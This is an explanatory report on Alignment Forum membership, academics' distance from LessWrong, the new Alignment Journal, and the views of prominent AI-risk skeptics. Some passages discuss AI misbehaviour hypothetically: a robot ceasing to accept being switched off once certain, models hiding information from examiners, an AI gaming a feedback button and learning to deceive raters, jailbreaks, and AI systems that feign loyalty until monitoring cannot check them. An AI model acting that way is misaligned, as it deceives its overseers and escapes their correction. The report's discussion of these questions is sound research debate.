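But members can also publish their own work without anyone's approval, which journal editors normally can't. Hase mainly missed the freedoms of an author. He wanted to answer comments on his own review, post his ideas and respond to other people's. He didn't ask in his complaint to choose what others read. Because the forum offered direct posting only as part of membership, he had to meet the standard for an editor to post directly.

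The software could in principle have separated these powers by letting a second class of member post directly without being able to promote anything. That would not have satisfied the researchers who valued the forum for being closed, since they also cared about the quality of what members wrote. The need for trustworthy curators therefore justifies a high bar for promoting other people's work, but a high bar for direct posting depends on the separate claim that more authors would mean worse posts and comments.

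The comparison also leaves out editors' accountability. Habryka is probably right that outsiders find it hard to discover how to join an editorial board, but journals usually print their editors' names, and authors know whom to write to. The Alignment Forum has no public list of members, and in spring 2021 a moderator could not tell Hase who was responsible for admitting them.

Shah also suggested that the forum resembled conversations between researchers at a conference. Those are typically private, so by comparison the forum is unusually open, because anyone can read along. But he thought the comparison did not suit Hase's case, since the review was close to a literature survey that a journal could have published. He also doubted that conferences were as open as their rules suggest. Reviewers may not see authors' names, but authors still have to follow norms that only existing academics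 know, many of which have little to do with quality.

When Habryka pressed him on whether the forum was really more closed than a journal, Shah proposed that they stop using the word "closed" and distinguished what academics could do from what they would believe they could do. After reading the discussion, he thought that outsiders could get their writing onto the forum more easily than into academic venues. He had not thought so before because he had not regarded a LessWrong post as a submission, since it had not seemed to him that anyone was carefully deciding whether to promote such posts. He expected that academics would still see the forum as less open than academic venues.

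If Shah, a member, did not recognise LessWrong as the place to submit work, a newcomer from a university would be unlikely to. Better explanations could correct that impression, but authors had no assurance that someone would consider their work until the review queue was introduced later.

### Was Hase refused for being a skeptic?

Nothing suggests that the moderators refused Hase because he doubted the risk from AI. He wrote that he wanted his complaint to help the AI safety community, and that his good opinion of that community outweighed his negative reactions to the forum. Hase and Shen called natural language explanations, in which a model describes its reasoning in ordinary words, a critical area for AI safety. They also recommended more work on explaining the behaviour of AI agents, which they thought was plausibly the most important part of interpretability for people concerned about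 existential risk. They wanted to know more about how models might hide information from the people examining them.

Someone can support safety research without thinking the risk is high, and Hase did not say in the complaint how likely he thought a catastrophe was. But the reasons Habryka gave him concerned Hase's record and references, and nobody in the discussion mentioned his views on the risk.

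The case therefore can't show how the moderators would have treated a skeptic with the same record. But a well-qualified skeptic might lack membership for reasons unrelated to their skepticism. Someone who publishes at machine learning conferences and rarely posts on LessWrong could be as hard for the moderators to assess as Hase was, or the moderators might never have considered them.

It is not clear whether Hase later became a member. His LessWrong profile still listed the review in May 2026 but did not mention membership, and neither he nor the moderators seem to have announced a change. He stayed in the field. By July 2025, his Bluesky profile listed Stanford and Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, as his affiliations, Anthropic, an AI company, as his previous employer, and AI safety and interpretability as his interests (Hase, 2025). That career would probably have given him the papers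 and references that Habryka asked for, but it does not prove that anyone invited him.

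## Do academics stay away because of the membership rule?

The membership rule probably keeps a few academics away, but most of those who have complained in public had other reasons. The moderators rejected Hase's application, and no other academic seems to have published a similar account. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads a research group on alignment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), never posted on LessWrong because he found its community unwelcoming. Michael Cohen, who worked on AI safety at FHI in Oxford, got his work onto the Alignment Forum but thought people there showed almost no interest in it.

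A more generous membership rule would have solved much of Hase's problem, but it would have done little for people who did not want to post or whose posts drew no response.

### Hadfield-Menell never tried

Hadfield-Menell criticised LessWrong on Twitter over five days, and Habryka argued with him for most of that time. This was probably in 2025, because one participant wrote that GPT-4 had come out about two years earlier, and OpenAI released that model in March 2023.

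Hadfield-Menell began with a story about an economist who wrote a paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. The paper worked out what would follow from certain assumptions, but according to Hadfield-Menell, readers kept objecting that the assumptions were false, and nobody discussed the theory. The economist asked him what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell would not identify the economist, so nobody could check the story. Habryka doubted it because he thought LessWrong was unusually good at separating an argument's logic from the truth of its premises.

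Hadfield-Menell then turned to his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a robot play a game in which both score points according to what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to work it out from what the person does.

A related paper by the same group shows why a robot's uncertainty can make it safer. Suppose a robot thinks a plan is equally likely to gain a person 10 points or lose them 6. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person stops every bad plan, the average rises to 5, so the robot does best by letting the person switch it off. But once the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 points, it expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if it is mistaken about the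 plan. LessWrong users call this "the problem of fully updated deference", and it was their main objection to CIRL.

Hadfield-Menell said he had never claimed that CIRL solved alignment. He meant it as a framework for describing alignment problems precisely and comparing possible solutions. Yet he said that for ten years people from LessWrong had come to his lab and approached him at conferences to persuade him that it was not a solution. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong had a similar experience. He based this estimate on impression, though two other researchers joined the discussion with complaints of their own.

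Habryka replied that LessWrong had discussed the idea in more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He thought readers were responding to Russell, the better-known co-author, who had promoted CIRL in books and talks as much closer to a solution. He searched the site and could not find a comment in which Hadfield-Menell corrected the misreading. Habryka thought that if Hadfield-Menell had posted, people would have engaged in depth and quickly changed their minds.

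Hadfield-Menell answered that he had explained the idea in person to many LessWrong users and saw no reason to post where he expected a hostile reception. He wanted people to judge a paper by what it claimed, while Habryka considered it normal to judge an idea by everything its authors said about it, including in books and tweets. They never settled the disagreement. A researcher used to anonymous review will find Habryka's approach unfair, but someone deciding whether to build AI systems in a certain way has good reason to read what the authors recommend elsewhere.

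Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at CHAI, where Hadfield-Menell developed CIRL, partly agreed with each of them. He accepted that Russell had presented the idea differently and more often, and that Hadfield-Menell had not tried to correct this on LessWrong. But he thought the discussion there had not been very good or charitable, and guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper. He added that academics made the same mistake, since some CHAI papers treated CIRL more like an algorithm and peer reviewers had harshly criticized a later paper because they missed the distinction.

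Chan's examples count against Hadfield-Menell's claim that other researchers understood the idea without trouble, but not against his claim that LessWrong users kept seeking him out to argue. Habryka eventually agreed that Hadfield-Menell's own version of CIRL had received little attention, and called that sad. He had just realized, through a conversation with a friend, that he had missed a point in the off-switch paper.

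When another participant asked Hadfield-Menell whether the Alignment Forum, which they described as invite-only, could provide the agreed body of work he wanted, he praised peer review because it lets everyone know what the standard is. He had no idea what the standard was on LessWrong and worried that it was whether Yudkowsky would like a post. He did not complain about Alignment Forum membership. Hase had also complained about unclear standards, but he was trying to join the forum.

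Herbie Bradley, another participant, had read LessWrong for more than a decade without joining in. He thought its publication standards and its founding assumptions about AI were wrong. He had also come to dislike academia, and thought reasonable discussion of AI now happened only in private chats and shared documents. An invitation to the Alignment Forum might not have changed his mind.

### Cohen took part, but few people responded

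Cohen designed an AI agent that plans for the worst among the explanations of the world it finds plausible, and defers to a human mentor when it is too unsure. He proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it will not aim to kill everyone but will perform at least as well as the mentor. A leading conference on AI theory published the paper. The Alignment Forum post about the paper had 22 upvotes and one comment when Cohen later described the paper's reception in an essay for effective altruists.

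He thought most safety researchers would have predicted that nobody could prove such a theorem, and had expected them to be more curious when somebody did. He accepted that his agent needed an impractical amount of computation and that its initial set of explanations had to include the true one, but he complained that people pointed to these problems without asking whether anyone could overcome them. In the Twitter discussion, he said nobody had treated him rudely, but he suspected interest was low partly because people who accepted the result would have to lower their estimate of the risk.

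A reader who had put another of Cohen's papers on a syllabus thought Cohen was overselling the theorem, since it depended on being able to build such an agent. The reader also said that very few people in the community had the background to follow the paper. Habryka also blamed the paper's density, and said that equally dense papers with more alarming conclusions were ignored too. He offered to look for a more approachable way to present it.

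Nobody seems to have compared the responses to reassuring and alarming papers that are equally technical, so Cohen's suspicion could be right. But his post appeared on the Alignment Forum, so lack of access cannot explain the silence. He also put the probability of AI killing everyone above 10 percent in the essay, so he was not a skeptic of AI risk in general.

The unnamed economist had also taken part, but received the wrong kind of attention. So did Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher and regular LessWrong author, who had proposed in a post that several alignment problems interact strongly and that researchers should study them together. Yudkowsky's comment on the post began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise", and Hadfield-Menell cited it as a reason not to post. Kulveit pointed out that the comment's Alignment Forum score was only 1 before he drew attention to it,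 which he took to mean that experienced users had voted it down. They may well have, but an academic reading the comment would notice its tone before its score.

### Can votes and comments replace peer review?

In 2018 the Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. They chose an online forum because they thought it could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

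Cohen argued in his essay that votes and comments on such forums do not amount to peer review. Commenters are often not experts, and because they cannot stop publication, authors take their objections less seriously. An argument can run six replies deep without being resolved, but the post still stands and hardly anyone reads the argument. The community also takes for granted several claims that nobody has defended to outsiders' satisfaction. Cohen did not know which of these differences mattered most.

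He described how a weak claim could become accepted. Someone writes a post that gives an intuition for it, and others call it worth looking into. After enough repetition it sounds plausible, and researchers start work that assumes it is true. His example was the claim that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He knew of no peer-reviewed paper or academic book that defended it.

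Cohen's main argument, however, was that a small group should not expect to invent, by reasoning from first principles, something better than peer review. Many communities have looked for good ways to establish the truth together, and as far as he knew every academic discipline has adopted it. The argument is weaker if peer review in AI has broken down, and even Hadfield-Menell said it had got so bad that the field was losing it as a check. But Cohen could answer one common excuse for avoiding peer review, that outside reviewers would not understand the arguments about AI risk. His own paper arguing that advanced AI would very likely cause human extinction under certain conditions had passed review at a publication backed by a major AI association.

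Cohen's remedy conflicts with Hase's. Hase wanted the forum to admit more people, while Cohen wanted experts from outside the community to be able to block publication. Admitting more academics might improve the comments, but it would also let more people publish without review.

### Why safety researchers avoid academic venues

Some of the distance between academics and safety researchers comes from safety researchers who do not try to publish in academia. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about the reasons they gave him. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which seems to date from late 2025, lists the three he heard most: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they do not know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy or do not want to.

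Krueger also wrote that LessWrong puts academics off by endorsing claims without enough support, such as the claim that AI systems will be rational agents. Some established researchers, he wrote, conclude that its users are on "mount stupid", the point at which people know very little but feel very sure. He has said in an interview that each side fails to appreciate the other's perspective. He doubts that technical work alone can make AI safe and thinks people will have to agree not to build certain systems, which would require wide support in academia.

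Transformer, a publication about AI, reported the Alignment Forum's membership rule correctly but presented it as one example of a closed community. It did not quote anyone who stays away because of the rule. Most of the causes it gives do not involve the forum. University departments cannot afford to train the most advanced models, and safety researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years do not want to wait for journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

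Personal ties matter too. Many safety researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and their friends and partners often work in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. The forum's moderators have used a similar shortcut.

Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The Alignment Forum named Open Philanthropy's researchers among its typical members. Because this funding gives Transformer a reason to go easy on the community, its criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility from an outsider. But the criticism relies mostly on interviews, which cannot show how many academics feel shut out.

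One reader commented on the Transformer article that the field was less isolated than the article suggested. The reader said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, published at a main conference. The reader also said that the UK government's AI Security Institute had held a conference to attract academics and offered £15 million in grants, but could fund only half the projects it wanted to. If the reader is right, academics can increasingly work on alignment without using the forum.

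### What defenders value

Transformer granted that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions and usually offer faster replies than traditional venues. Habryka called LessWrong far more welcoming to outsiders than almost any other place to publish research. Newcomers can read past discussions there to learn what the community expects. He said that an outsider who submits to a journal typically waits more than six months for a confusing private rejection, and that publishing on existential risk from AI was "absolute hell" before 2022.

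Esben Kran, a researcher who shared some of Hadfield-Menell's criticisms, replied that machine learning was much better, with thorough reviews within a month. Habryka agreed that it was better than most fields, but said the field still had no natural place for a lot of alignment research.

His defence hardly applies to people like Hadfield-Menell and Bradley, who chose not to post on LessWrong at all. Speed also matters less to an academic who needs publications that a hiring committee will count.

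### A separate forum

A moderator once wrote that the founders of the Alignment Forum just wanted a public place to discuss alignment, and that the team never intended it to be the central place for all such discussion. Now that the field was much bigger, the moderator wished alignment researchers had another forum.

That would suit academics who want to discuss their work without involving LessWrong. But the moderator wanted it partly for more freedom to shape the existing community's culture and background assumptions. Academics could then gather on the new forum and people who share LessWrong's outlook on the old one, making the two groups more separate. The moderator expected changes within months, but the two sites are still connected.

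A smaller idea was to make forum posts more useful in academia. In a discussion on *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, a LessWrong page for brief notes, one participant considered letting authors request a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give to papers, to make their posts easier to cite. Another mentioned a new neuroscience site that gives every post a DOI. Almost everyone who had posted on that site so far was an organiser or a close friend of one.

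### The Alignment Journal

A new peer-reviewed journal may give academics more of what they want. Its founders announced it in 2026, and *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) opened submissions to everyone on 22 October. The founders had argued in *An Alignment Journal* that forums are extremely fast but give very uneven feedback, often with no deep expert review except for the most popular work. Academic institutions also give experts little credit for informal reviews. The journal therefore pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and will publish a summary of the reviews with each paper.

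The Alignment Journal now lists four papers under review on its site and has found three of the nine reviewers it wants for them. One paper surveys the limits of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including pessimism (Cohen's approach) and the assistance game (also called CIRL). The journal does not seem to have published any papers yet, but it has been open for only a few weeks.

In *The Alignment Journal*, a post about the journal's organisation and scope, the founders named the eight senior editors who decide what to publish, so authors can see who will judge their work. The editors include Hadfield-Menell, Kulveit and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. Members of a separate advisory board can take on complaints against the editors. The Alignment Forum does not name its members or its board.

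The journal rejects without review any survey that lacks deep synthesis and any interpretability result that lacks a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Hase's review of 70 papers might have had trouble getting published there too. The journal aims to help design superintelligent AI that shares human values, so a skeptic who thinks such AI is impossible may feel no more at home there than on the forum. The founders admitted in *An Alignment Journal* that the project could fail or become a bottleneck where people chase status.

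### How much the rule can explain

Most academics who stay away do so long before the moderators would consider inviting them. Hadfield-Menell stopped before posting, and the economist gave up after posting. Cohen got onto the forum but didn't reach the audience he wanted. Of these cases, only Hase's depended on a membership decision.

The rule can still do indirect harm. Someone who dislikes LessWrong has few ways to earn an invitation. A reader of Transformer who learns that professional alignment work is not enough for membership may also decide not to try. Such people rarely write about it, so public complaints probably understate how many stay away.

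Still, Hadfield-Menell's work for the journal suggests that neither the subject nor the people kept him away. He is willing to judge papers alongside LessWrong regulars when the standards are published and reviewers assess the paper itself. Opening up membership would not create those conditions on the Alignment Forum. Someone could survey machine learning researchers about whether they had heard of the rule and why they did not post, but nobody seems to have done so.

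## Which prominent skeptics of high AI risk are known to be members?

Of fourteen well-known skeptics of high AI risk, only Rohin Shah is a confirmed member of the Alignment Forum. He is a mild skeptic who in 2019 saw a roughly 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction if people with his concerns did nothing more to prevent it. Nine others have written for LessWrong or the forum, but neither they nor the moderators seem to have said publicly whether they are members. The remaining four are critics from outside the field who do not seem to have posted on either site.

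### Four views that people call skepticism

People use "skeptic" and "optimist" for at least four views about misaligned AI, and one person can hold several of them:

- Alignment is probably easy. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two machine learning researchers, took this position in 2023.
- The risk is real but well below the pessimists' estimates. Shah thought so in 2019, as did Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC.
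- The standard arguments for catastrophe are weak. Someone can believe this and still think that a catastrophe is possible for other reasons.
- The subject does not deserve much attention, at least for now. The economist Robin Hanson came close to this view in 2019.

In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarised the research group AI Impacts' interviews with four relatively optimistic people: Christiano, Hanson, Adam Gleave and Shah himself. All four found the traditional arguments for AI risk fairly unconvincing and thought a sudden jump in AI's abilities unlikely. They also expected machine learning researchers to work on the problem once there was more evidence of it.

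They drew different conclusions about what to do. Hanson thought perhaps a hundred people should follow the problem, and that most work on it would be wasted until there was a concrete design to examine. He also worried that if thousands of AI safety "fans" kept predicting doom and it did not come, people would learn to ignore the subject. Shah agreed with almost all of this, although he noticed that it was more or less an argument against his own job.

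Gleave thought there was about a 10 percent chance that alignment was as hard as it would be under a caricature of MIRI's position, in which any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. He still supported safety work, arguing that some organisations were trying very hard to build human-level AI and that the field was not doing the careful engineering that would make it reliable.

When AI Impacts published its general impressions of the interviews, one reader worried that people would take "optimistic" to mean that nobody else needed to worry about AI. The reader thought this would misrepresent at least Shah, Christiano and Gleave.

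### Doubts about what AI will be able to do

A person may doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe because they expect it to stay weak for a long time, or because they expect powerful AI to be safe. Hanson was optimistic partly for the first reason. He expected intelligence to consist of many modest tools that people would have to find one by one, and thought human-level AI was probably centuries away. Shah gave a very rough 50 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, but still thought powerful AI would probably go well.

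Doubts about AI's capabilities become less convincing as AI improves. When the OpenAI Foundation announced in 2026 that Christiano was joining its board, he wrote that capabilities had advanced very rapidly in the past year and that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

Newer optimism can also depend on AI being weak. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a LessWrong post online by March 2026, describes people who have become more hopeful because current models seem nice and can reason a little about ethics. The author basically trusts current models too, but mostly because they could not seize power if they tried. That reason gives little basis for trusting a more capable model.

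Estimates also change when people count different outcomes. One participant in a LessWrong discussion lowered their estimate of doom from about 10 percent to under 5 percent, then gave a figure closer to 20 percent about a year later. They explained that the lower figure had probably covered only extinction, while the higher one included outcomes such as permanent totalitarian rule. They had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic about the technical problem. A skeptic's estimate should therefore be reported with its date and the outcomes it covers.

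### What counts as evidence of membership

This section counts a person as a confirmed member only if they or a moderator has said so, or if a page on the forum identifies them as one. Posts, comments, profile pages and karma are evidence of participation but not of membership, since non-members can have all of them. If there is no statement either way, the person's status is unknown.

Participation on LessWrong is weak evidence of Alignment Forum membership. A LessWrong index that includes *Open & Welcome Thread—November 2019* (2019) also lists "Halloween", a post by AI Impacts founder Katja Grace that links to her blog. The post is evidence that she used LessWrong, but it has nothing to do with the Alignment Forum's decisions about members. A similar index, which includes Ruby's *Open & Welcome Thread—October 2019* (2019), lists a post by Alex Turner on how to define an AI system's impact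 on the world. Although that post is alignment research, it does not establish whether Turner could post on the forum without review.

Being named in a discussion is even weaker evidence of membership, because people who have never visited the site can be named too. For example, in *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019* (2019), a participant guessed why Matthew Barnett and three other people supported interpretability research.

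People can easily check their own status, because the AI Alignment Forum shows non-members a notice that includes the words "you are not a full-member". Hase and at least one other user have said publicly that they were not members when they wrote. None of the fourteen skeptics seems to have said this, so no one in the table below is a confirmed non-member.

The rule is strict and probably leaves some real members unconfirmed. Christiano is the clearest example. *Welcome & FAQ!* lists ARC among the members' organisations and recommends that newcomers read *Iterated Amplification*, a series of posts "by Paul Christiano of ARC". But it names no individual members, and professional alignment work is not enough to qualify for membership. Counting Christiano as a member would mean guessing from his employer and reputation, and the same reasoning would have made Hase's refusal hard to predict.

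### What is known about each person

The dates in this table are those of the stated views. Some of these people may have changed their minds since.

| Person | Position | Date of view | Participation | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Risk real but lower than pessimists say, at about 10% | 2019 | Wrote a series for the forum's launch and answered comments there | Confirmed in 2019 |
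| Paul Christiano | Risk real but lower than pessimists say, at about 10–20% | 2022 | Wrote a series that the forum recommends | Unknown |
| Adam Gleave | Standard arguments weak, but safety work worthwhile | 2019 | LessWrong author | Unknown |
| Alex Turner | Many standard arguments wrong | 2024 | LessWrong author since at least 2019 | Unknown |
| Quintin Pope | Alignment probably easy | 2023 | LessWrong author | Unknown |
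| Nora Belrose | Alignment probably easy | 2023 | LessWrong author and commenter | Unknown |
| Katja Grace | Gaps in the standard argument, but favours slowing AI down | 2022 | LessWrong author since at least 2019 | Unknown |
| Robin Hanson | Too early to deserve much effort | 2019 | Wrote for LessWrong in its early years | Unknown |
| Boaz Barak | AI takeover less likely than pessimists say | 2022 | LessWrong author | Unknown |
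| Matthew Barnett | Standard arguments weak | 2025 | LessWrong author | Unknown |
| Yann LeCun | AI not an existential threat | 2023 | None found; someone else posted a debate he took part in | Unknown, no trace of participation |
| Melanie Mitchell | AI not an existential threat | 2023 | None found | Unknown, no trace of participation |
| Arvind Narayanan | Catastrophic misalignment highly speculative | 2025 | None found | Unknown, no trace of participation |
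| Gary Marcus | Unreliable AI a more pressing danger than superintelligence | 2023 | None found | Unknown, no trace of participation |

### Rohin Shah

The October 2019 exchange about haphazard promotion confirms Shah's membership, because an administrator named him among the eight people who could move others' posts to the forum, a power ordinary members did not have. He had been on the AI Alignment Forum since it launched in 2018, when his series on value learning was one of its introductions to the field.

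AI Impacts interviewed Shah in August 2019. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, published on 31 October, Bergal (2019) reported that he gave an unusually high chance, 90 percent, that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. AI Impacts' fuller summary describes a narrower estimate, that AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" even if longtermists, people who give special weight to the far future, did nothing more about it. Shah uses the phrase to mean an AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want.

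Shah's main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually. Researchers would see smaller failures before a catastrophic one and would fix them, because nobody wants to build a machine that works against its makers. He acknowledged that this depended on whether researchers solved the underlying problems or only patched the symptoms. He expected them to solve the problems and did not know why other people's intuitions differed.

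He also doubted the usual picture of a dangerous AI as a system with a goal, a model of the world and a procedure for finding the actions that best achieve the goal. He thought systems trained by trial and error were more like collections of rules of thumb that happened to earn high rewards. He expected those rules to become more general as AI became more capable, but still not to separate neatly into goals and knowledge. He argued that people are similar, since they can be talked into new goals and do not single-mindedly gather power to protect their old ones.

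He guessed, unusually for the time, that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they improved, because they would begin to use the same concepts as people. He thought a system ten times as intelligent as a person would probably still think mostly in terms people could follow. Much more advanced systems might use alien concepts, but by then people could have the earlier systems check them.

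Shah was less worried than most about a race between developers. In his view, a company that goes a little faster gains a little more influence but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies, including its own staff. If everyone understands this, he reasoned, each developer does best by being careful. He would have worried more if some developers did not believe in the risk, or if a small lead could give one of them decisive power.

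Most of this depended on gradual progress. Shah put the chance of doom at 70 percent if AI's abilities instead jumped suddenly, though he was much less sure of that number than of his others. Combined with his overall estimate of 10 percent, this implies that he thought a jump fairly unlikely. Its chance could be at most one in seven, because one seventh of 70 percent is already 10 percent.

In response to the interview, one Forum user objected that Bergal had given no evidence that 90 percent was unusual among safety researchers, and feared that people would become more pessimistic because they thought everyone else was. The user argued that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe was enough to bring people into the field, so many researchers might privately agree with Shah. Someone suggested in reply, based on private conversations, that Shah was more optimistic than most safety researchers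 in the San Francisco Bay Area who were deeply involved in the subject, and especially than people at MIRI.

Another participant pointed out that people had described the 90 percent figure in three different ways, some much broader than others. Shah chose the narrow version about extinction. He added that he might have said 80 or 95 percent at another time of day or with slightly different wording, but probably not 70 or 99.

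The same participant then asked about disasters in which humanity survives, such as AI corrupting people's values or locking in bad ones. Shah said his estimate could range from almost zero to over 90 percent, depending on what people's "actual" values were. When pressed on the near-zero figure, he realised he had left out cases where an AI works against people without killing them all, and corrected himself. He leaned towards thinking things would go well if everyone had a helpful AI assistant, because people learn from mistakes, tend to be cautious, and came through the Industrial Revolution without a permanent disaster. He was less certain of this than of his view on extinction.

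A colleague of Shah's thought his point about rules of thumb should make people more worried, because engineers could replace bad goals with better ones if the goals were separate from the AI's intelligence, but would find it harder even to examine them if the two were mixed together. Shah answered that he doubted a further premise the standard argument needs, that the agents people build will be optimising some objective.

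About five months after the interview, Shah wrote that he still broadly agreed with what he had said but would change the emphasis. Most of his optimism came from expecting clear warning signs and from finding the arguments for doom inconclusive. His more technical points were examples of how things could go well, and he gave them less weight. Shah's case shows that a member, and even a moderator, could publicly defend a lower estimate of the risk. He was already a well-known alignment researcher at CHAI who thought the work was worth doing.

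### Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose

Pope and Belrose disagreed with the pessimists much more strongly. In November 2023 they published an essay under the name "AI Optimists" arguing that AI is easy to control. Belrose explained on LessWrong that by "optimism" they meant the belief that alignment is easy, along with a couple of ethical and political values. She was not bothered that most safety researchers were more worried, because she thought people who choose to work on AI safety are more likely to be pessimists already. She considered herself at least as well placed to judge as they were.

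Pope and Belrose argued in their essay that developers have advantages over AI that parents and teachers do not have over children. Developers can inspect a neural network's internal workings and control everything it experiences in training. Pope and Belrose therefore expected even superhuman AI to remain more controllable than people for the foreseeable future. They thought each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, and they saw no obvious point at which this would have to stop.

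A researcher who replied on LessWrong accepted several of these points, agreeing that being able to see inside a network is an advantage, that evolution is a misleading guide to how training shapes an AI, and that AI systems could learn to imitate human judgements of value. The researcher was "very optimistic" about systems not much smarter than the smartest people, but worried about far smarter systems, which people would release into a world they could not fully monitor.

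The same researcher used a thumbs-up button to illustrate the problem. Suppose that during training a person presses the button exactly when they are happy with an AI's answer. The AI could learn to make people happy or to get the button pressed, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. If it learned the second goal, it might later find a way to get the button pressed without making anyone happy. The researcher saw no strong reason to expect training to favour the first goal over the second. If an AI learns that hiding mistakes earns better ratings than failing honestly, the ratings will train it to deceive people.

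They also disagreed about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Pope and Belrose regarded jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI, since a person is still making the model do what they want. The researcher replied that the attacker had controlled the model but the developer had failed to, because the developer wanted a model that never broke the rules.

The idea that each generation of AI could keep the next under control drew the most careful criticism. Another participant thought it would work if each generation and its successor were both really loyal to people. But developers may only manage something weaker, such as monitoring and safeguards that prevent a new system from causing a disaster while it does useful work. If every AI smarter than humans were secretly waiting for tasks that people cannot check, these safeguards would seem to work for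 generation after generation until the AI reached such tasks. The participant thought this weaker control could still be very useful, but that people would probably need something better eventually. Another commenter agreed and saw reasonable hopes for the approach, but did not think a risk estimate below 1 percent was right without a concrete proposal and an argument for it.

In February 2024, Pope and Belrose published another argument on LessWrong, about whether training produces deceptive AI. Some pessimists reason that far more possible goals would lead an AI to fake good behaviour in training than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a faker. Pope and Belrose replied that the same counting would predict that neural networks almost always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, because far more of the possible networks do that. Trained networks often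 do well on new examples, so counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces. Their argument removes one reason for expecting deception, but does not prove that deception is unlikely.

Some LessWrong users disliked the "optimist" label more than the arguments. One feared it would divide people into tribes, and denied that the existing community was generally pessimistic, pointing to Shah and Christiano. Another called this denial "playing dumb", saying that the communities around LessWrong were plainly pessimistic by comparison. The first user also praised the detail of Pope and Belrose's arguments and said the arguments had made people they knew somewhat more optimistic.

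LessWrong users therefore considered both authors' arguments seriously. Neither the authors nor a moderator seems to have mentioned whether the two were Alignment Forum members, so their status is unknown.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano is a skeptic only compared with people such as Yudkowsky. In his AI Impacts interview, he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that more work might halve the loss. He started by assuming that few things can be that harmful, because otherwise the future would have no value left.

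A reader of Shah's summary questioned this reasoning because such losses multiply rather than add. If ten separate dangers each removed 10 percent of the remaining value, about 35 percent of the original value would be left, so there could be many such dangers.

Christiano had better reasons for optimism. The argument for doom depends on several things going wrong together, and he saw many points where it could fail. The problem might not exist, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. He gave each of these a decent chance, and any one would be enough to avoid doom. He also thought that the failure to solve alignment so far was weak evidence that it was impossible, since researchers usually solve clearly stated problems about algorithms, or prove them impossible, within ten years. Shah disagreed with this last point because nobody had stated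 alignment that clearly.

In December 2022, Christiano put the total risk at around 10–20 percent and called this "high enough to obsess over". His 2026 statement for the OpenAI Foundation contained no number, so it does not show whether his estimate has changed. Still, the statement makes it hard to describe him as thinking alignment is easy.

### The others whose status is unknown

Barnett's stated view is the most recent in this group. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to critics who told them that their work at Mechanize, an AI company, would destroy the world. They wanted to answer the case against them but complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or unifying text. A reader of a repost on the EA Forum replied that Yudkowsky had long ago answered people who accept only empirical evidence. The essay attacks the arguments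 for doom, which is different from giving a low probability of doom, so Barnett belongs with those who think the standard arguments are weak.

Turner was known for mathematical work on why AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power, but he has changed his view of arguments he helped develop. In March 2024 he argued on LessWrong that many common arguments for existential risk from AI are wrong, though he still thought AI could be dangerous.

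Grace published a long list of gaps in the basic case for AI risk in October 2022. Two months later, she criticised people for treating any nonzero force as if it were unlimited. She argued that even if companies have some incentive to build dangerous AI, that does not mean nothing can slow them down. She used this argument to support slowing AI down, so she differs from skeptics who want people to stop worrying.

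Barak, a computer scientist then at Harvard, wrote with Ben Edelman in November 2022 that AI would change the world but was unlikely to take it over by outplanning everyone. They argued that exceptional long-term planning brings limited benefits because the world is so unpredictable, and that people with AI tools for shorter tasks could compete with an AI that plans far ahead. Their position is partly a doubt about what greater intelligence can achieve, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four views.

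### Critics outside the field

LeCun's arguments drew attention on LessWrong, but that is not evidence that he used the site. In 2019 he debated with Stuart Russell and others on Facebook about whether an AI would try to protect itself and gain power whatever its goals were. LeCun thought an AI would have such drives only if people built them in, and that engineers could add safeguards to its objectives. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team posted the debate on LessWrong on 4 October, according to a LessWrong index that includes *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* (2019). The post received 221 points and 61 comments, far more than most posts that month.

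In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how well AI systems understand things, argued that AI research does not pose an existential threat. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argued in April 2025 that people should think of AI as a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. They considered catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discussed.

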